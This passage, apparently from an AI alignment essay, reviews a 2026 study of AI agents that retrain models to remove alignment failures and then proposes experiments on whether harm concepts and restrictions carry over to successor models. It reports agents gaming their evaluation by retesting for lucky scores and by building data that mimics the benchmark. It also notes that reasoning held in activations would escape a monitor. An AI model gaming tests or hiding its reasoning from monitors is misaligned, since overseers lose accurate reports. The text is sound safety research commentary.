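Successors don't have to inherit a restriction if the developer or the parent AI can teach it to each one and test the result. This is a strong reply for today's models. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that retrain other models to remove known failings.

They chose ten failings, such as deception, power seeking and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, received a score and tried again. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

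share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed across three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another would score √(0.8 × 0.2), or 40%, and one that left any benchmark unimproved would score zero.

For all ten failings, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and it still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. This wasn't an equal comparison, because the humans had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result. The agents had less success with some failings, such as sycophancy, the habit of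 giving in to a user's mistaken belief, where the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap in two comparisons.

One experiment closely resembled a parent model training its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable (158 against 156 on Epoch AI's index). Sonnet 5 tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 examples and brought the early version to 65% in simulated audits for all ten failings. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training.

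So a slightly weaker AI can help teach a stronger one, at least when both are language models from the same company. But the early version had already received some training on alignment-related data. Since Sonnet 5 was working to raise the audit score, the 65% may also slightly overstate the result.

The main experiment also left out the kind of successor that would be hardest to teach. Chen and colleagues used a model only if it already scored above 5% on every benchmark for the failing, because a score near zero might mean the model lacked the necessary ability. They therefore tested whether training can get a model to use abilities it probably already has. About three quarters of the agents' methods used text the target model had written. For disguised harmful requests, the agents combined safety training with edits to the model's refusal direction. A successor without a concept of harm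 could not supply useful examples or a refusal direction to edit.

Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A restriction might therefore pass every test after re-teaching and then weaken during the next stage of training. Developers could re-teach it at the end, but then they would be relying on a late addition to a system whose main training had worked against the restriction.

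Knowing what to test is also a problem. Agents need a benchmark to improve on, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failings have none because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. The paper's other title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, is more precise about this. In most of the audits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge, so the audits could find only behaviour that Claude classified as bad. If a parent model failed to detect a kind of harm, it would not teach its successor about that harm or lower the successor's score for causing it.

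Tests can miss even serious problems in current models. In its assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic says its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company has since added tests for the behaviour, which should help if the next model fails in the same way.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this could happen without any sabotage by the AI doing the research. Much alignment work has no clear right answer, so an AI could produce convincing research with a critical error that neither people nor other AIs would notice, leaving everyone confident that the next system was safe. Small failures could also accumulate. If each replacement had a 98% chance of keeping or relearning a restriction, the restriction would have about a 67% chance of lasting through 20 replacements. According to The Decoder,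 Anthropic has raised a similar concern that rare cases of misalignment could compound as AI systems build their successors.

Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by retesting the same model in the hope of a lucky score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The monitor could read such remarks because the agents reasoned in words, but a parent AI that reasoned in activations would leave no comparable record.

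If a successor already understands harm and people know how to detect its failures, they can teach it the restrictions again, so it doesn't need to inherit them. Both conditions will probably hold for the next few generations of language models.

### Experiments that could separate the hypotheses

Researchers could learn more by changing what current models share, starting with small models. One experiment would use a simulated village whose inhabitants have bodies that tire, break and heal. The simulation would contain no words and no variable called "injury". Researchers would train a model to predict what happens next, label the recorded events afterwards by whether someone was hurt, and fit a new probe.

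For comparison, the researchers would also fit the probe to the raw input and to an untrained network, as McGrath's group did with AlphaZero. In a simulation, they also know who was really hurt, so they could include villagers who hide a limp or fake one and see whether the probe detects the injury or only the appearance of one.

The table gives the predictions for this experiment and four others. Each experiment measures how well a new probe detects harm, compared with the same probe on an ordinary language model.

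| Experiment | If concepts persist everywhere | If they persist while data and lineage are shared |
|---|---|---|
| Train on the village, without human text | About as well | Little better than on an untrained network |
| Remove passages about harm from the training text | Nearly as well, because the consequences of harm remain in the text | Worse with each further removal |
| Train for a long time on a reward that ignores harm | As well at the end as at the start | Worse as training goes on |
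| Let the model reason without words | Equally well at every step | Worse with each step since the last word |
| Let AI agents choose the data and design | About as well, whatever they choose | Well only if they keep human text |

None of these would be decisive alone. If injury appeared clearly in the village model, a sceptic could object that people had designed the villagers and given them human weaknesses. If it didn't appear, a supporter could say the village was too simple. Repeating the experiment with villages designed by different teams would help with both objections.

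Researchers should also test the effects of data and architecture separately. They could train four models: a transformer and a recurrent network on ordinary text, and another of each on village data. If both text models represented harm well and both village models did badly, the difference would come from the data. If only the transformers did well, the earlier successes would depend more on architecture than the chemistry results suggest.

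Researchers would need a separate test to find out whether the restriction transfers along with the concept of harm. They could teach one model to refuse certain harmful actions, then train ten copies as successors, with different random seeds, on a reward that the restriction doesn't affect. If representing harm is enough to preserve the restriction, all ten should refuse about equally often. If the outcome depends on chance, as AlphaZero's choice of opening seemed to, probes for the concept of harm should score about the same on all ten, while refusal rates vary widely. A second version could reward the successors for breaking the rule, to measure how large the reward must be before they stop following it.

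Researchers could then test how well the restriction lasts by training the successors further on harmful examples. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) uses such a test to study whether safety learned in one model's original training can pass to other models through distillation and withstand later fine-tuning.

Researchers can already afford to build a miniature version of the AI-designed successor. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost around $960, plus the GPUs. Researchers could ask the agents to build the best possible small model for some practical task, rather than to fix a failing, and let them choose the data, objective and architecture. The agents would need much longer than 30 minutes of training per attempt. They also shouldn't know that a test for harm will follow, because they might train the model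 to pass it. In Chen's study, ten of the attempts that involved cheating used training data built to resemble the benchmark.
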